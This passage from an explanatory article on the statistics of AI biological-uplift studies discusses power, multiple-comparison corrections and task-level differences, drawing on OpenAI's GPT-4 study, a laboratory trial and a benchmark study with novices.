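| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 46% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 77% |

The superforecasters' predictions came closest to the actual success rates of 6.6% and 5.2%. Even if they had been exactly right and models had doubled the success rate, the trial would more likely than not have found no statistically significant effect.

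The overall forecast of a 15-point gain lies well outside the trial's 95% interval, so the result was a surprise. In a second survey, 26 of 65 forecasters lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, which seems reasonable because the trial did not rule out a small gain. The median forecast was that 11% of people with models would complete the core sequence if the trial were repeated in 2030.

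A larger trial would be hard to organise. At the control rate that Hong and colleagues found, detecting a doubling of the odds with 80% power would take about 315 people per arm, four times as many as they had. Their trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a post from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. One of the trial's co-authors, who wrote the post, argues that finding people able to run such studies is a bigger obstacle than money, since most of the costs are fixed. Time is another problem, as four new frontier models came out during the trial.

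### Power calculated after the result

Hong and colleagues also calculated power after the trial and report about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 on the core sequence, and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. The formula above gives slightly lower figures, 34% and 68%. Many statisticians warn against calculating power after a study, but they mainly object to a different calculation, known as observed power.

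Observed power is the power a study would have if the true effect equalled the study's own estimate. *The Abuse of Power* (Hoenig and Heisey, 2001) shows that it adds nothing to the p-value, because each p-value corresponds to exactly one observed power. A result with p = 0.05 has an observed power of about 50%, however many people took part. On the core sequence, where the treatment arm did slightly worse, observed power is about 2%, which only reflects the high p-value.

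Task E in the example suite shows the difference. Its estimated gain is 20 points, so its observed power is 27%, the same as the power calculated earlier for a true gain of 20 points. The arithmetic is identical, but observed power uses the estimated gain, while the earlier calculation used an assumed one. If task E's estimate had been 10 points, its observed power would have been 10%, but the design's power to detect a 20-point gain would still have been 27%. Hong and colleagues likewise used odds ratios of 2 and 3 instead of their own estimates, and took only the control arm's success rate from the data.

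Observed power can also mislead. Among non-significant results, higher observed power means weaker evidence of no effect, but some people argue that high power makes that evidence stronger. By that reasoning, task D, with an observed power of 38%, would be better evidence that the model does not help than task G, with 6%, even though the estimated gain is 25 points on task D and 5 on task G. Hoenig and Heisey call this the power approach paradox.

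Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) notes previous warnings against applying the criticism of observed power to every power analysis done after data collection. But Hoenig and Heisey object to one use of the kind of calculation that Hong and colleagues made. Power describes only what a study could have found, so it would be wrong to argue that an odds ratio of 3 is unlikely because the trial had 73% power to detect it and found nothing. A task in the example suite might have an estimated gain of 29 points, just short of significance. The design has 97% power to detect a gain of 58 points, but 58 lies inside that task's 95% interval, so the data do not rule it out.

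The 36% figure is uncertain because it depends on a control rate based on five successes. The 95% interval for that rate is about 3% to 14%, and across that range the power to detect a doubling of the odds varies from roughly 20% to 50%. Gelman and Carlin add that researchers often use low power to excuse a disappointing result. This criticism applies less to Hong and colleagues than to most, because they had published their planned analysis and also report the wide interval, which leads to the same conclusion.

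### A pilot with ten people

In the much smaller pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience attempted a three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with the model finished, and one of the five without it did. After a second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without it. Laboratory tests confirmed the product for three people with the model and two without it.

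The first-attempt gain of 40 points is as large as any in the example suite, but Fisher's exact test gives it a two-sided p-value of 0.52. With five people per arm, a result is significant only if the arms differ by at least four people. If the true success rates were 60% and 20%, a study of this size would have 14% power. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which probably made the arms' results more alike.

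The researchers acknowledge that the pilot was too small for statistical significance, but they value detailed description more than a yes-or-no test. For example, observers in their laboratory noticed that an earlier version of the chatbot kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Such observations can help a developer see how a model helps or hinders people, and they don't require a large sample. But they can't show that people do better with the model than without it, because that requires knowing how well similar people would have done without the model.

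The pilot report suggests making the treatment group about as large as one divided by the probability that a real attacker would give up after a failure. If that probability is 1%, the group should have about 100 people, so that researchers can detect successes that occur about 1% of the time. With 100 people, though, the chance of seeing at least one such success is only 63%. Raising it to 95% would take about 300 people.

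It also recommends tasks that almost no one can complete without a model, since a task that most of the control arm can do leaves little room for uplift. Such tasks work well if the model enables many people to succeed. But if the model only multiplies a small chance of success, a very hard task will produce too few successes in either arm to compare, as happened in Hong and colleagues' study.

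## Multiple comparisons: when to correct and what the correction costs

Small groups make a study likely to miss real gains. Testing many tasks makes false positives more likely, because each extra test can produce a significant result by chance. If a model helps with none of eight tasks and researchers test each one at the 5% level, the chance of no false positives is 0.95⁸, or 66%, so the chance of at least one is 34%. With 20 tasks, the chance of at least one rises to 64%.

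That 34% is the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive among a set of tests (the "family"). The chance of a false positive on task A alone is still 5%, however many other tasks the researchers test. Much of the argument over correction is about which of these two probabilities matters.

### Three corrections on the example suite

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For eight tasks, the threshold becomes 0.05/8 = 0.00625, which keeps the family-wise error rate at or below 5%. This holds whether or not the tests are independent, and whichever tasks have real gains. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* uses the term "strong control" for a guarantee that covers every combination of true and false hypotheses.

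Holm's method gives the same guarantee with easier thresholds after the first.

1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, the next with 0.05/6, and so on.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the results before it are significant.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

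1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the result ranked k a threshold of k × 0.05/8.
3. Find the largest k whose p-value is at or below its threshold. That result and all those ranked above it are significant.

| Task | Two-sided p | One-sided p | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0077 | 0.0038 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
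| B | 0.020 | 0.0098 | 0.00625 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| C | 0.046 | 0.023 | 0.00625 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| D | 0.096 | 0.048 | 0.00625 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| E | 0.18 | 0.091 | 0.00625 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| F | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00625 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| G | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.00625 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| H | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.00625 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

With two-sided tests, no task remains significant under any of the three methods. With one-sided tests, task A remains significant under Bonferroni and Holm, and tasks A and B do under Benjamini-Hochberg. The same data can therefore support a headline of uplift on anywhere from zero to four tasks. The count reaches four with uncorrected one-sided tests, where task D is also significant.

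A false discovery rate of 5% is an average over many studies, some with no false positives and others with several, so it can't be read as the share of false results among the two that survived here. If the model helps with nothing, the method limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, just as Bonferroni does. It finds more results significant than Bonferroni only when several p-values are small, which suggests that some of the gains are real.

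Because the method works back from the largest qualifying rank, one task's result can affect whether another is significant. If one more person in the treatment arm had completed task D, its gain would have been 30 points, with a one-sided p-value of 0.023. That is below the threshold for rank four, so tasks A to D would all have been significant. Task C would have become significant even though its own result had not changed.

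### What correction costs

In the example suite, the Bonferroni correction raises the smallest estimate that would count as significant from 29 points to 41 (with two-sided tests). If the true gain is 20 points on every task, the power of each test falls from 27% to 8%. About half of such studies would then find no significant gain on any task, compared with 8% without correction. Any gain that was still significant would be estimated at more than twice its true size.

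More participants can make up for the lost power. With the correction, researchers need about 154 people per arm instead of 95 to have 80% power to detect a rise from 40% to 60%. Across the eight tasks, the total rises from 1,520 people to nearly 2,500.

### Testing the whole suite at once

Someone who only wants to know whether the model helps with any tasks, rather than which ones, can run a single test of the whole suite. This often has more power than testing each task separately and correcting for multiple comparisons.

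The count test measures how likely it is to get at least the observed number of significant results if the model made no difference. Each of the eight tests would then have a 5% chance of being significant. The probability of no significant results is 66.3%, of exactly one 27.9%, and of exactly two 5.1%, so the probability of three or more is about 0.6%.

A sign test uses only the direction of each estimate. If the model makes no difference, each estimate is like an independent coin toss, equally likely to be positive or negative. Of the 256 possible outcomes for eight estimates, 9 have seven or more positives, so the one-sided p-value is 0.035.

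Both tests suggest that the model helps on at least one task in the suite, even though no task's result remains significant after a two-sided correction. The count test is fragile, though. If task C's gain had been 25 points, only two results would have been significant, and the count test's p-value would have been 0.057.

Both calculations also require the task results to be independent, so they would not be valid if the same people did all eight tasks. With a correlation of 0.5 between the estimates, the probability of three or more significant results rises from 0.6% to about 4%. The probability of seven or more positive gains rises from 3.5% to 22%, so the sign test would provide almost no evidence of uplift. Comparing one total score per person avoids the problem.

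### The case for and against correcting

The argument for correction is that people select which results to emphasize. Someone reporting the example suite will probably feature tasks A, B and C because they are significant. If the model helped with none of the eight tasks, the smallest p-value would still be below 0.05 in about a third of studies, and the report would feature the task that produced it. *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing* (Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from molecular biology. If 20,000 biological markers are tested at the 5% level, about 1,000 will be significant even if none is related to the disease.

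The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argues against correcting at all. According to *A comprehensive review of methodologies and application to use the real-world data*, he objects to the "universal null hypothesis" that chance explains the findings, because science assumes that nature follows discoverable laws. He also points out that correcting reduces false positives but causes more real effects to be missed. His objection has some force in uplift research when a model can do all eight tasks well by itself. It would be strange if such a model helped nobody with any of them, so there is less reason to guard against that possibility. The objection has less force when nobody knows whether people can turn the model's answers into results.

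Researchers also defend leaving p-values uncorrected because each test answers a separate question. Hong and colleagues did not correct across the individual tasks in their laboratory trial, arguing that each one "reflects a distinct laboratory skill" and that correction would be overly conservative. *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* (Rubin, 2024) argues that a claim about one task rests on one test, so its error rate stays at 5% however many such claims researchers make. Rubin accepts that they should correct if they will claim an overall effect whenever at least one test is significant.

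Rubin is right about the arithmetic. His argument works for a reader who wanted to know about task A before the study began, but less well for one who chose task A because it has the smallest p-value in the table. The second reader would have chosen a different task if that task had happened to have the smallest p-value.

Hoffmann and colleagues make a similar objection. In their example, a company tests three doses of a drug, finds that only one has a significant effect, and markets that dose. The company could say that it tested three separate hypotheses and so didn't need to correct. Hoffmann and colleagues propose that researchers correct if and only if they emphasize some results over others because of their small p-values. The family then consists of all the tests whose results could have been emphasized in this way. A study that gives every result equal emphasis needs no correction,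 but it can't then recommend acting on the significant ones alone.

By this standard, Hong and colleagues' reason for not correcting is sound for their results table, which treats the tasks alike. It is less sound for their abstract, which says that the treatment arm did better on four of five tasks, "most notably" cell culture. With four tasks as secondary outcomes, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.0125. The cell culture result misses it both among all participants (p = 0.059) and among those with near-complete attendance (p = 0.025).

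Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that "emphasis" is open to interpretation, and that readers may pick out the significant results even if the researchers do not, which are both weaknesses of the rule. They suggest publishing adjusted p-values next to the raw ones for readers who want to pick out results. They also quote the 2025 edition of CONSORT, the reporting guideline for randomised trials, which asks researchers to say how they dealt with multiple tests, or that they did nothing.

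Splitting a study into separate trials does not remove the multiple comparisons problem. *Adaptive designs in clinical trials* suggests that researchers deciding whether to correct consider what they would have done if each comparison had been its own trial. In the example suite, each task has its own participants, so eight teams could have run it as eight separate trials. Nobody would expect each team to correct for the other seven. But someone who read all eight papers and acted on the best result would still be selecting from eight comparisons, just as if they had all come from one study.

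### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

In January 2024, a correction for multiple comparisons determined how the public heard about one of the first large uplift studies. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested whether GPT-4, then the company's most capable model, helped people find information relevant to making a biological threat. The participants were 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone had internet access, and half of each group also had GPT-4. The experts who had GPT-4 used a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions.

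Each participant did five research tasks, one for each stage of the process. Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which came from participants with GPT-4. The researchers also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

| Group | Gain in accuracy (10-point scale) | Gain in completeness (10-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
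| Experts | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Students | 0.25 | 0.41 |

OpenAI ran one-sided tests for each outcome, task and group. None of the gains was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, and the company concluded that GPT-4 "provides at most a mild uplift". Five outcomes, five tasks and two groups make 50 tests, so the threshold was 0.001 if all of them formed one family. With 25 people per arm, a gain would then need to be about 1.1 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being significant, compared with about 0.7 without correction. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if the researchers had assessed only that and made no correction.

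OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, which it treated as a threshold for increased concern. On almost every task, more people reached that score with GPT-4 than without it, but again no difference was significant. OpenAI said that choosing a meaningful threshold was an unsolved problem.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was a mistake. In his view, Bonferroni is for "fishing expeditions", in which researchers try many comparisons without a clear hypothesis. OpenAI had one obvious question, whether access to the model makes people more accurate, and the natural way to answer it was to combine the accuracy scores and run one test. The footnote implied that this test would have been significant.

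Marcus was right on his main point, that a single question calls for a single test and that correcting for 50 tests answers a different question. But a single test needs no correction only if the researchers chose it before seeing the data. Total accuracy was one of five outcomes measured in two groups, and nothing in the footnote indicates that OpenAI had singled it out in advance. Marcus himself recommended a larger study of experts with one preregistered test (one the researchers publicly commit to beforehand).

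Some of his other arguments are weaker. He noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks in the analysis of high scores, and compared this to five coin tosses all coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results were not independent. If the five estimates had a correlation of 0.5, the chance would be 1 in 6. He also pointed to one task on which 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold, against 1 of 25 without it, and called this a fourfold increase. Fisher's exact test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.17 for that difference, and correcting for the fact that he picked the task after seeing the results would raise it.

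OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply. It had already warned in its report against relying only on significance tests for this kind of question, and acknowledged that a study with 100 participants could detect only very large effects. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, wrote that without the correction "the results would have been statistically significant". This claim is broader than OpenAI's footnote, which covers only total accuracy. Walsh thought neither this study nor a similar one by the RAND Corporation should count as conclusive.

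The finding also applied only to the models of its time. According to *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, OpenAI reported later in 2024 that o1-preview, unlike GPT-4o and older models, was significantly more useful than Google to trained experts planning such an attack.

### When a missed uplift costs more than a false alarm

OpenAI's report notes that standard statistical methods aim to limit false positives, but in a risk assessment a false negative could do much more harm. A false alarm may delay a useful model or lead to unnecessary safeguards, while a missed uplift may lead a developer to release a dangerous model without safeguards. *The Impact of COVID-19 on Mortality in Italy* compares such situations to an airport metal detector, which people set to go off too often because missing a weapon is much worse than searching a passenger unnecessarily.

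Whether to correct depends on how common real gains are and how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In the example suite with one-sided tests, Bonferroni cuts the false-positive rate on a task without uplift from 5% to 0.6%, but raises the chance of missing a 20-point gain from 62% to 88%. If half the tasks in such studies had a 20-point gain and half had none, correction would add almost six misses for every false alarm it prevented. It would be worthwhile only if a false alarm were about six times as bad as a miss, which is hard to believe for a dangerous task. If only one task in ten had such a gain, correction would be worthwhile unless a miss were at least one and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

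Correction also makes a weak study more likely to favor a developer who would prefer to find no uplift, because a stricter threshold makes a significant result harder to get. In most research, correction works against the scientists, who hope for a significant result. Hoffmann and colleagues say that their principle does not help when researchers hope to confirm that there is no effect, and they suggest equivalence tests for that case, which includes a developer's claim that uplift is absent. A non-significant result after Bonferroni correction is even weaker evidence for that claim than a non-significant result without correction.

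Researchers still need to account for multiple tests, because if every evaluation produces a few false alarms, people will stop responding even to the real ones. *Analysis goals, error-cost sensitivity, and analysis hacking* (2021) describes both rejecting corrections entirely and demanding them in almost every analysis as unjustifiable extremes. When missing a real effect would have serious consequences, researchers can set a more lenient threshold in advance, such as 10% or 20%, and treat a positive result as a reason to investigate further.

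### Matching the method to the question

The right analysis depends on what the reader intends to do with the answer.

| Question | Suitable analysis | Result in the example suite |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model help with anything in the suite? | One test of the whole suite | p = 0.006 (count test) or 0.035 (sign test) |
| Does it help with task A, which we chose before the study? | Uncorrected test of task A | p = 0.008 |
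| Which tasks can we publicly say it helps with, if even one false claim would be serious? | Holm | None with two-sided tests, A with one-sided tests |
| Which tasks deserve a larger follow-up study? | Benjamini-Hochberg | None with two-sided tests, A and B with one-sided tests |
| How much does it help with each task? | Estimates with intervals, or partial pooling, which also uses the other tasks' data | For task A alone, 40 points (11 to 69) |

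Holm suits the public claim because it limits the chance of even one false positive. Benjamini-Hochberg suits the follow-up list because a few false leads waste some money but do little other harm, as long as most leads are real. Holm gives the same protection as Bonferroni and is never less powerful, so Bonferroni has little advantage beyond being easier to calculate by hand.

### Tests that nobody counts

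A correction covers only the tests that researchers include in it. They may have chosen among several analyses for each task, and every option is another chance to get the result they want. If each of the eight tasks had three possible analyses, all independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. Different analyses of the same data usually overlap, so the real figure would be between 34% and 71%. An eight-test Bonferroni correction would not account for the extra analyses.

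In Hong and colleagues' cell culture results, whether the models made a significant difference depended on which participants the analysis included and whether it measured success or time to success. It also depended on the statistical test. The researchers had planned to use a z-test, which relies on the normal distribution, but switched to Fisher's exact test because so few people were completing some tasks. For the full group, the z-test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.04 for success in cell culture, while Fisher's exact test shows no significant difference in success rates on any task.

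After the trial, the researchers also reduced the amount of virus that counted as success in the virus production task to a fifth of the original requirement, because participants had received too little material to meet it. Changing a scoring rule like this can create or remove a gain. But the researchers made both changes before they knew which participants were in which arm, so they could not have chosen the options that produced the result they wanted. Readers can't assume the same about a study if its researchers don't report when they settled the rules.

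Analysis choices can also make a significant result non-significant. Greenland (2026), in *Reforming Statistics*, calls this "null hacking" and gives the example of a study of antidepressants in pregnancy and autism in children. The first analysis found a hazard ratio (a comparison of rates over time) of 1.59, with an interval from 1.17 to 2.17. After the researchers changed how they adjusted for differences between the groups, the ratio was 1.61, with an interval from 0.997 to 2.59. The estimate barely changed, but it was no longer significant because the wider interval included 1.

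A developer could also make a worrying result disappear by testing a few more tasks that the model is unlikely to help with, unless the study plan specifies, before anyone collects data, which tests will be corrected together (the family). *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) notes that researchers are free to choose the family and often follow custom more than principle. In the example suite, task A has a two-sided p-value of 0.0077, which would be significant in a suite of six tasks, where the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0083. Adding tasks G and H, on which the model shows almost no effect, lowers the threshold to 0.00625, and task A is no longer significant.

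## Why uplift differs from one task to another

A model can really help more with one task than with another. But measured gains can also differ because researchers scored the tasks differently, gave the control arm more help on one of them, or made one too hard for anyone to complete. Larger samples reduce chance variation but don't remove these artefacts.

### How the scale can create a difference

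Suppose a model triples the odds of success on three tasks that differ only in difficulty.

| Control rate | Treatment rate | Gain (points) | Risk ratio | Power with 95 people per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 9 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 50% | 75% | 25 | 1.5 | 96% |
| 90% | 96% | 6 | 1.07 | 43% |

The model helps equally with all three tasks when measured by odds ratio, but in percentage points it helps about three times as much with the middle task as with the hardest. A study with 95 people per arm would almost certainly find a significant gain on the middle task, but would find one on each of the other two only about half the time.

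The best scale for uplift depends on the purpose. A risk assessor usually wants to know how many more people would succeed, which the difference in percentage points measures. An odds ratio is more useful for checking whether a model works in much the same way on easy and hard tasks.

Some differences don't depend on the scale. If a model raises the success rate on one task and lowers it or leaves it unchanged on another, the uplift differs between the two tasks on all three measures.

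### Floors and ceilings

A ceiling effect occurs when the control arm does so well that there is little room for improvement. Suppose 17 of 20 people in the control arm completed task G in the example suite, and 18 of 20 in the treatment arm. The gain would be 5 points, as in the table (though the standard error would be about 10 points instead of the simplified 15). The study could not have found a significant gain on task G however good the model was, because even if all 20 people in the treatment arm had succeeded, Fisher's exact test would have given a two-sided p-value of 0.23.

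A floor effect occurs when almost nobody succeeds. If one person in the control arm completed task H and nobody in the treatment arm did, the 5-point loss in the table would be due to one person's result. The treatment arm would have needed seven successes to show a significant gain.

Floors and ceilings can reflect a model's true uplift, or they can be artefacts of the test. If novices can already do a step without a model, the uplift on that step is small, and a risk assessor should believe the result. But if the test contains only easy questions, the model might still help with hard ones. A floor can mean that the work is beyond novices even with a model, or only that the time limit was too short or the pass mark too strict.

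Partial credit can help separate these cases, though it can also change which task looks weakest. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the treatment arm finished ahead on virus production and behind on cloning, but the order reversed on the intermediate milestones the researchers had set in advance.

### Eight biology benchmarks and 57 novices

In the benchmark study that Zhang and colleagues published in February 2026, novices with access to several leading models did significantly better on seven of eight suites than novices with only the internet.

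| Suite | Who did it | Tasks | People per task | Control to treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 10 people | 60 | 2 | 5% to 28% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | the same 10 | 40 | 2 | 10% to 41% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | the same 10 | 40 | 2 | gain |
| LAB-Bench | the same 10 | 28 | 2 | gain |
| World Class Biology | the same 10 | 20 | 2 | gain |
| Humanity's Last Exam | the same 10 | 18 | 1 | gain |
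| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | 47 others | 3 | 15 | gain |
| Long-Form Virology | from the same 47 | 1 | 15 | 58% to 53% (not significant) |

Ten people supplied the data for six of the seven gains. They came mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, and worked on the questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single coding task, either with models or without.

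Alternating helps cancel out differences in ability because it compares people with themselves. But if the ten participants were unusually good at using chatbots, all six gains would be too large, and adding more questions would not help. This is a real possibility, since some of them had worked on evaluating or prompting language models.

Two other features of the design could have pushed the results in opposite directions. People may have learned things from the models that helped them on later questions they answered without a model, which would make the uplift look smaller. They also knew when they had been denied a model, and most earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. Zhang and colleagues mention this pay as a reason nobody would cheat, but it also gave people without a model little reason to persist with a hard question, which would make the uplift look larger.

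The headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times "more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, so novices with models were right about 3.4 times as often, a gain of 12 percentage points.

The choice of scale also affects which test seems to show the most uplift. The pathogen test score rose by more percentage points (31, against 23 on the virology test), but the virology score rose by a larger factor (5.4, against 4.0).

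The scoring rule also affects the size of the uplift. Both of these tests ask people to mark every correct statement in a list, and an answer with one mistake scores nothing. If a question has five statements and a person judges each one independently, someone who judges 55% of statements correctly will get the whole question right 5% of the time, and someone who judges 77% correctly will do so 28% of the time. Those are the two scores on the virology test, so a fivefold gain in the score could come from a 1.4-fold gain in judging statements. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many statements people would have had to add or remove to reach the right answer, and the treatment arm still did better, so only the size of the gain depends on the strict scoring.

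### The one null result

On Long-Form Virology, a design problem in six parts, the control arm scored 0.582 and the treatment arm 0.534. Several features of this suite could explain why the models didn't help, but the study can test only some of these explanations.

| Possible explanation | What the data can show |
|---|---|
| Everyone received the key published paper, so the models had less to add | Nothing directly, because nobody did the task without the paper |
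| The instructions left out a required section | It affected both arms and only the last part, and the control arm was already ahead by then |
| The participants were different from those who took the written tests | Similar people gained from models on two of the three other coding tasks |
| The models refused to help | The platform logged requests to the models, so the researchers could check |
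| Chance | With 15 people, it is hard to rule out |

Zhang and colleagues favour the first explanation, and Scale AI, the company whose researchers led the study, repeats it in a summary for the public. Models are good at finding the right literature, and giving everyone the paper removed the need for it. The control arm also scored far higher on this task than on the two written tests, although that comparison is weak because graders gave partial credit here. But giving everyone the paper only explains why the gain might be small, not why the control arm did better on three of the six parts while the treatment arm did significantly better on one.

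Chance could easily explain that. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, which is a guess, the 95% interval for the gain would run from about −25 to 15 points. The significant gain on one part is also weak evidence, since it is only one of six comparisons.

The omitted section is the easiest explanation to dismiss because it does not favour either arm. It accounted for 3 of the 10 criteria used to grade the models' own answers to the last part, and the researchers scored people on the other 7. This makes people's scores hard to compare with those of models working alone.

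To test the explanation about the paper, researchers would have to randomly assign both the paper and the model, which makes four groups. They would need about four times as many people as this study had, or 60 in total, to measure the paper's effect on uplift as precisely as this study measured uplift itself.

### What the control arm is given

Uplift depends on the control arm as much as on the model. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task without the model and 55% succeed with it, an uplift of 45 points. If both groups are then given a paper that raises the success rate without the model to 50% but leaves the rate with the model at 55%, the uplift falls to 5 points, even though the model's capabilities haven't changed.

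Whether this is an artefact depends on the threat. A study that supplies the paper gives a fair estimate of how much a model helps someone who already has the paper, but the estimate is probably too low for someone who would first have to discover that the paper exists. Uplift on two tasks is therefore hard to compare if the researchers did the literature search for participants on only one of them.

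The usual control condition is somewhat artificial. Zhang and colleagues told control participants to avoid the AI summaries that now appear in search results. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the control arm could read discussion forums but could not post questions or email anyone. These restrictions make the comparison cleaner, but the studies then measure uplift over a kind of internet access that few people have. The restrictions will also affect some tasks more than others, because a search summary or a helpful stranger may answer only some questions.

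### Seven of eight, or two of four

The count of seven in eight depends on how the researchers grouped the tasks. The same results could support several other headlines.

| What counts as one result | Significant gains |
|---|---|
| Each suite | 7 of 8 |
| Each suite, with the three coding tasks in one suite counted separately | 8 of 10 |
| The same, with the six parts of Long-Form Virology also counted separately | 9 of 15 |
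| Coding tasks only | 2 of 4 |

The suite with three coding tasks counts as a win, but everyone in both arms scored zero on one of the tasks. This is a floor effect, and it doesn't rule out a large uplift on that task. If about eight people had access to models for it, a true success rate as high as 31% would be compatible with no successes.

The two arms may also have failed for different reasons. One participant without a model wrote that web searches and documentation had been "completely ineffective". Another, who had models, reported never feeling particularly stuck. These are only two people, but such a difference would not show up in the scores, because someone who has no idea where to begin and someone who is confidently wrong can both score zero.

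Even the largest gain in the study, on another of the three coding tasks, is based on very few people. The average score was 0.167 without models and 0.778 with them. If people could only pass or fail, those averages are consistent with 1 of 6 people passing without models and 7 of 9 passing with them. Fisher's exact test then gives a two-sided p-value of 0.04, which would have been 0.12 if one fewer person with models had passed.

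### Knowing what to do and being able to do it

Many tasks require people to work out a plan and then carry it out. A model is likely to be better at helping with the planning. Suppose it raises the share of people with a workable plan from 40% to 80%. If 90% of those with a workable plan can carry it out, the success rate rises from 36% to 72%. If only 20% can, it rises from 8% to 16%. The model helps equally with planning in both cases, but the success rate rises by 36 points in the first and 8 points in the second.

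This could explain why novices gained so much from models on written tests but so little in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The trial's cloning task seemed to be a clear example. Participants first had to choose the right DNA pieces from a list and decide how to join them, which they could do entirely on a computer. Then they had to do the work by hand. Of the 60 people with models who requested any materials, 56 requested the right ones by Hong and colleagues' count, but only 12 produced the right result. Lack of practical skill looked like the main obstacle.

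*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes a reanalysis of that task by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and RAND, a research institute. They found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of which were right, so they checked the participants' laboratory notebooks to see what each person had used in their last attempt.

| Treatment arm, cloning task | Original count | Recount |
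|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had the right pieces | 56 | 33 |
| Had the right pieces and a suitable method | not counted | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Apparent success rate of the practical work | 21% (12 of 56) | 41% (12 of 29) |

About half of the people who got as far as requesting materials never had a workable plan, often because the models gave them bad advice. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, says that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong".

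The recount suggests that better advice could have made a large difference. If all 60 people had had a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12, and the treatment arm's success rate would have been 32%, compared with 18% in the control arm. This estimate is probably too optimistic, because the 29 who found a workable plan may also have been better at practical work. Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper figure and say that nobody can know how the others would have done with the right plan.

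Another limit of the recount is that it covers only the treatment arm. It shows where people with models failed, but without the same figures for the control arm, it can't show whether the models made people more or less likely to find a workable plan.

SecureBio had already taken a position on this. Nine days earlier, its blog published *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Bostock and Mak, which warns against relying on a lack of laboratory experience to stop attackers. Mak worked on both articles. But the recount uses the participants' own notebooks, so other researchers with access to them could check it.

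Rodriguez and colleagues add that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. If they are right, the null result on cloning may already be out of date. But this evidence concerns the models' answers, and a new trial would be needed to show whether novices can act on those answers.

### How well people use the model

On several of the suites in the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models would have scored higher by copying a model's answers. Models alone scored 49% on the molecular biology test, while novices with models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, models alone scored 61% and novices with models scored 42%. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, novices with models scored 28%, compared with 21% for the best model alone.

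Differences in uplift between tasks can reflect how people use a model as well as the information it can provide. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and that most people checked at least some of the answers. Checking is sensible, but it can lower the scores of novices who can't tell which answers are right.

The gap could also widen as models improve. Hindustan Times reported in May 2026 that the latest models scored 55% to 61% on the virology test by themselves, about twice what the novices scored with older models. How much this improves users' scores is an open question.

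Using a model more does not necessarily help. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people who exchanged more text with the models were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, though the interval was wide (odds ratio 1.39, from 0.71 to 2.73). Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to think the models were less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

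### A task on which AI made people worse

The clearest evidence that a model's effect can really differ between tasks comes from management consulting. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short course on how to use it.

About half of the consultants developed an idea for a new shoe, in 18 small steps such as proposing concepts and drafting a press release. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the steps, worked 25.1% faster and got better marks (about 5.8 out of 10, compared with 4.4). People without AI already finished 82% of the steps, which limited how many more GPT-4 could help people complete.

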